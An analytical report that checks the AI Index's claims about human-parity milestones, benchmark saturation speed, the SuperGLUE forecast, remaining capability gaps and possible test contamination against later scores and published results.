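| Milestone | Human side of the comparison | Material | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Professional translations, judged by crowd workers | Single news sentences, half of them first written in English | Overstated |
| Speech | Professional transcribers | One set of telephone calls | Held only on the test |
| Skin cancer | 21 dermatologists | Photographs of biopsied lesions | Held only on the test |
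| Diabetic retinopathy | Graders in a national screening program | Eye photographs from that program | Held for gradable images |
| Dota 2 | Amateur teams | Live games under restricted rules | Held, and soon surpassed |
| AlphaFold | None; rival research groups | Unpublished protein structures | Held |

The two groups differ most clearly in how narrow their data was. The retinopathy images came from the screening program where the system would later be used, whereas Switchboard and the skin photographs covered only part of what a transcriber or dermatologist deals with. The Dota 2 test was also narrow, but the claim covered only the restricted version of the game.

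The strength of the human opponents mattered less than one might expect to whether a claim held up. Twenty-one dermatologists are a strong comparison group, but the result did not carry over to a more varied set of patients. The Dota 2 claim held even though the opponents were amateurs, because it was only about amateurs. The human translators were also strong, since even the crowd workers' scores favored them once Toral and colleagues excluded the sentences first written in English.

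Judging items one at a time is a problem only when the real task connects them. For example, a news article has to make sense as a whole, so scoring its sentences separately misses some errors, but a patient's eye photograph can be graded without seeing anyone else's. The games and the protein contest avoided the problem of lenient judges because a match has a winner and protein predictions can be compared with laboratory measurements.

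Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since they are all milestones that researchers thought worth retesting. But they suggest checking, for any new claim of human parity, whether the test material resembles what the system will handle in practice and whether the scoring would reveal the errors that matter there.

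## Testing the claims about speed and remaining gaps

### How long benchmarks lasted

The table shows how long models took to match the human baseline on seven benchmarks that the Index has charted. "By" marks a date by which one model had certainly reached the baseline, though another model may have reached it earlier.

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | First score at or above it | Months |
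|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | May 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 13 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 90.2, around the end of 2020 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% | 90.0%, December 2023 | 39 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | March 2021 | 90% | 94.8%, by September 2024 | At most 42 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 81.2% | 87.7%, December 2024 | 13 |
| MMMU | November 2023 | 88.6% | None by February 2026 (best: 88.2%) | More than 27 |
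| OSWorld (using a computer) | April 2024 | 72.35% | 72.7%, by February 2026 | At most 22 |

Four of the seven benchmarks took one to two years, and the median is about 22 months. MMLU and MATH took more than three years. The result for MMMU depends on which human baseline is used. In the Index's chart, GPT-5.1 is the first model to score above the middle group of experts (82.6%), and it was released 24 months after the benchmark.

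The Index has also tracked benchmarks on which AI progressed more slowly. One is VQA, a test of answering questions about images that dates from 2015. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* gives a score of 76.4% for the best system in the 2020 contest and 80.8% for people. Yet the 2024 edition dates human-level performance in visual reasoning to 2020.

These times give little support to the 2023 edition's claim that benchmarks were saturating faster. The reading comprehension results fit the claim, since systems took 25 months to pass people on the first version of SQuAD and 10 months on the second. But SuperGLUE lasted longer than GLUE, and MMLU and MATH lasted longer than either.

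Scores did rise faster, though. Between each test's release and human parity, the best score rose by about 1 point a month on SuperGLUE and MMLU, 2 on MATH, nearly 3 on OSWorld and nearly 4 on GPQA Diamond. The comparison is rough, because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another, but it suggests that benchmark lifetimes did not shrink much partly because researchers kept writing tests on which models started with much lower scores.

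The table therefore fits the 2026 edition's phrase "a few years" better than its claim that hard tests saturate in months. Stanford HAI supports the faster estimate with a 30-point gain in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score on that test was still only 38.3%.

Better evidence came after publication. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, has no human baseline, so time to parity can't be measured, but its saturation can be dated. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 and 31.3% at the end of that year. The April 2026 edition described the benchmark as "designed to stay difficult". In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

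### The SuperGLUE forecast

The 2019 edition forecast a 90% chance that a single model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020, but none did. Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) resolved "No", with a final community forecast of 85%.

The Brier score, a common measure of such errors, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a 90% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.81. On Metaculus's own scale, where 100 is perfect and a constant 50% earns 0, the community scored −125.7.

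This score is harsh for a near miss. Google's T5 was 1.1 points below the threshold when the Index went to press, and a model reached the threshold about eight months after the deadline. But the scoring of a yes-or-no question ignores how close the result was, and the penalty for a wrong forecast grows with the forecaster's confidence. Still, a single miss is weak evidence of general overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on one in ten of their 90% forecasts.

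The exact date depends on which model is counted. *Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark* (Microsoft Research, 2021) gives 89.9 for a single DeBERTa model, just short of the threshold, and 90.3 for several copies combined. A day earlier, on January 5, 2021, Google's T5 + Meena, which the leaderboard listed as a single model, had scored 90.2, according to Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*.

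The forecasters probably assumed that progress would continue at its early speed. At launch the best model was nearly 20 points below people, as VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* notes. T5 closed all but about one point of that gap within five months, but the last point took more than a year.

Later forecasters instead underestimated the speed of progress. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users when a language model would meet or exceed the human baseline. Their median answer was March 11, 2021, but the question resolved ten weeks earlier, on December 30, 2020. Forecasting became easy once scores were close to the maximum. When MetaculusOutlooks (2020) asked what the top score would be in mid-June 2021, the community forecast was 90.5, and the actual score was 90.4.

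### Were yearly gains "marginal"?

The slow last point on SuperGLUE is an example of the ceiling effect: a test that is nearly full cannot show large gains.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) called yearly improvement on many benchmarks "marginal", and its numbers supported this. The best ImageNet system named the right object on its first guess for 91.0% of images, up 0.1 percentage points in a year. The best score for locating people's joints in photographs had risen 0.2 points since 2020. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the Index's steering committee said the team had left some benchmarks out of the report because they showed so little progress. Parli attributed this to the ceiling effect, since accuracy on most benchmarks had reached 80–90%.

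The 100% ceiling on accuracy does not fully explain the 0.1-point gain on ImageNet, because models still misclassified about 9% of the images and the gain removed only about 1% of those errors. Faulty or ambiguous labels may have put the practical ceiling well below 100%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) suggests two other explanations for stagnant scores, that AI had reached a plateau or that researchers had moved on to harder problems.

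Large gains on harder tests rule out a general plateau. Between 2023 and 2024, the best score rose from 59.4% to 78.2% on MMMU and from 38.8% to 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. Error rates fell by 46% on MMMU and 80% on GPQA Diamond, so greater room for improvement does not fully explain the contrast with ImageNet. The jump on SWE-bench, from 4.4% to 71.7%, is less reliable because the later score comes from the screened "Verified" subset.

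The choice of tests also hid progress that had already happened. When MATH came out in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of its problems. By 2023 the best score was 84.3%, but the 2024 edition lists MATH as new to the Index. The "marginal" claim was accurate for the tests in the 2023 edition, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a description of AI progress in general.

### What happened to the gaps

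The next table compares the main claims about remaining gaps with later scores. Where the last column gives no date for when a gap closed, it describes the most recent measurement listed, which may be out of date.

| Edition | Gap | Score when reported | Later score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dialogue and common sense | None given | See below | Mostly closed in conversation; common sense hard to score |
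| 2024 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 84.3%; people 90% | 94.8%, September 2024 | Closed within 5 months |
| 2024 | Visual common sense | 81.6; people 85 | 85, July 2024 | Level within 3 months |
| 2024 | Planning | About 34% | 57% on a different set, 2025 | Partly closed |
| 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | 38.3%, end of 2025 | Narrowing |
| 2025 | FrontierMath | 2% | 94%, September 2026 | Closed within 17 months |
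| 2025 | BigCodeBench | 35.5%; people 97% | None in the 2026 edition | Unclear |
| 2026 | Reading analog clocks | 50.6%; people 90.1% | – | Open in March 2026 |
| 2026 | Household robot tasks | 12.4% | – | Open in the 2025 contest |
| 2026 | Scrambled planning problems | 42% | – | Open in 2025 |

The 2017 claims are the hardest to check because they included no numbers. For dialogue, the closest to a direct test is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then chose which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character. This shows a model can pass for a person in a short chat, which is easier than being a reliable partner in a long one.

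One test of common sense, visual commonsense reasoning, asks a system to answer a question about a film scene and choose the right reason for its answer. Systems took more than five years to match people on it, longer than on any benchmark in the first table. The 2024 edition called visual commonsense reasoning a remaining weakness only about three months before systems matched people on the test.

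Whether models still have a gap in planning depends on what they are compared with. The 2024 figure is GPT-4's success rate on 600 problems about stacking blocks. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used 360 problems of eight kinds and compared models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, instead of people. The chart's figures add up to 205 problems solved by GPT-5 and 204 by LAMA. When the researchers disguised the problems by scrambling their descriptions, GPT-5 solved 152 and LAMA still solved 204. So the gap that remained in 2025 was between a general-purpose model and specialized software, and only on disguised problems. The chart does not show whether people would have done better on those problems.

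The BigCodeBench gap was probably overstated from the start. The 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark reported model scores of up to 60%, compared with the same 97% for people. The Index's 35.5% most likely comes from a harder subset, which would make the human score the wrong comparison. The 2026 edition dropped the benchmark. The best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the coding tests it uses instead, rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year.

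Models were much worse than people at reading clocks in March 2026, but the gap was shrinking. GPT-5, from August 2025, read about 11% of the clocks correctly, and GPT-5.4 read 50.6% seven months later. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models, which suggests that models read a dial differently from people.

The edition's highlights incorrectly say that robots succeed in 12% of "real household tasks". The number comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which takes place entirely in simulated homes, with no physical robots. The winning team's system fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit. The low score is still informative because the tasks are realistic and long, but the edition gives no human score for comparison.

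### Two gaps that had already closed

The April 2026 edition says that the best AI agent on OSWorld was within 6 percentage points of people. Its figure of 66.3% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4. Both scores are slightly above the human score of 72.35%.

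With 369 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 2.3 points, so these results are stronger evidence that the models match humans than that they beat them. The companies also used a repaired version of the test, while the human score comes from the original. Even so, the 6-point gap was out of date by the time readers saw it. The edition included both newer models elsewhere, with Opus 4.6 in its chatbot rankings and GPT-5.4 in its clock chart.

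The second case is more serious. Video-MMMU tests how well a model learns from educational videos, and Stanford HAI states that "as of 2025" no model had reached the human baseline of 74.4%. The best score in its chart is 66%, from the small model Keye-VL-1.5-8B. But OpenAI had reported 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google had reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

The OSWorld statement was true for the end of 2025 and later became outdated, but the Video-MMMU statement was already wrong for the year it describes. This error probably arose because the Index relied on a public leaderboard that lacked the newest commercial models. The chart's entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. Stanford HAI warns that later releases may have surpassed its scores, but that warning does not cover models that were already out.

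The omission also left the Index with less evidence for its own argument. Video-MMMU came out in January 2025, so models took at most seven months to match human performance on it, less time than for any benchmark in the first table.

### How forecasters compare

The Index did not predict that FrontierMath scores would rise from 2% to 94%, but hardly anyone else did either. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. By September, models had scored almost three times that.

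Forecasters who had access to the Index's figures also expected the gaps to last longer, which makes the Index's record look more ordinary. But this does not excuse the Video-MMMU claim, which required looking up a published score rather than predicting a future one.

### Did the models just see the answers?

Scores might rise because test questions leaked or because developers tuned a model to a particular test. Either would make progress look faster than it was and gaps look closed when they were not.

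The concern is well founded for older tests. VentureBeat's 2021 article on SuperGLUE cites a report that 60–70% of the answers language models gave on some benchmarks appeared in the training sets. Developers can also tune a model to rank well without seeing the answers. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to improve its place on a leaderboard, and of possibly training on test data, which the company disputed.

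New problems offer a better check, because a model cannot have memorized a question written after its training ended. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, but human experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems computed for days. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35, enough for gold. These answers were full proofs, so guessing a number would not have helped.

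MathArena tests models on contests soon after they take place. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on MathArena rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. A change in the mix of contests may explain part of this sudden rise, but the high accuracy is hard to attribute to leaked answers.

The FrontierMath result is also hard to explain by leakage. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But Epoch AI withheld some problems, and a model that scored 97.6% can have failed very few of those.

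Scrambled planning problems give a rough idea of how much a model relies on familiar wording. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when they were disguised (152 instead of 205). DeepSeek-R1 solved about two fifths fewer (93 instead of 157), but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 6% fewer (146 instead of 155). Familiarity therefore inflated some scores considerably, but it cannot account for most of the problems GPT-5 or Gemini solved.
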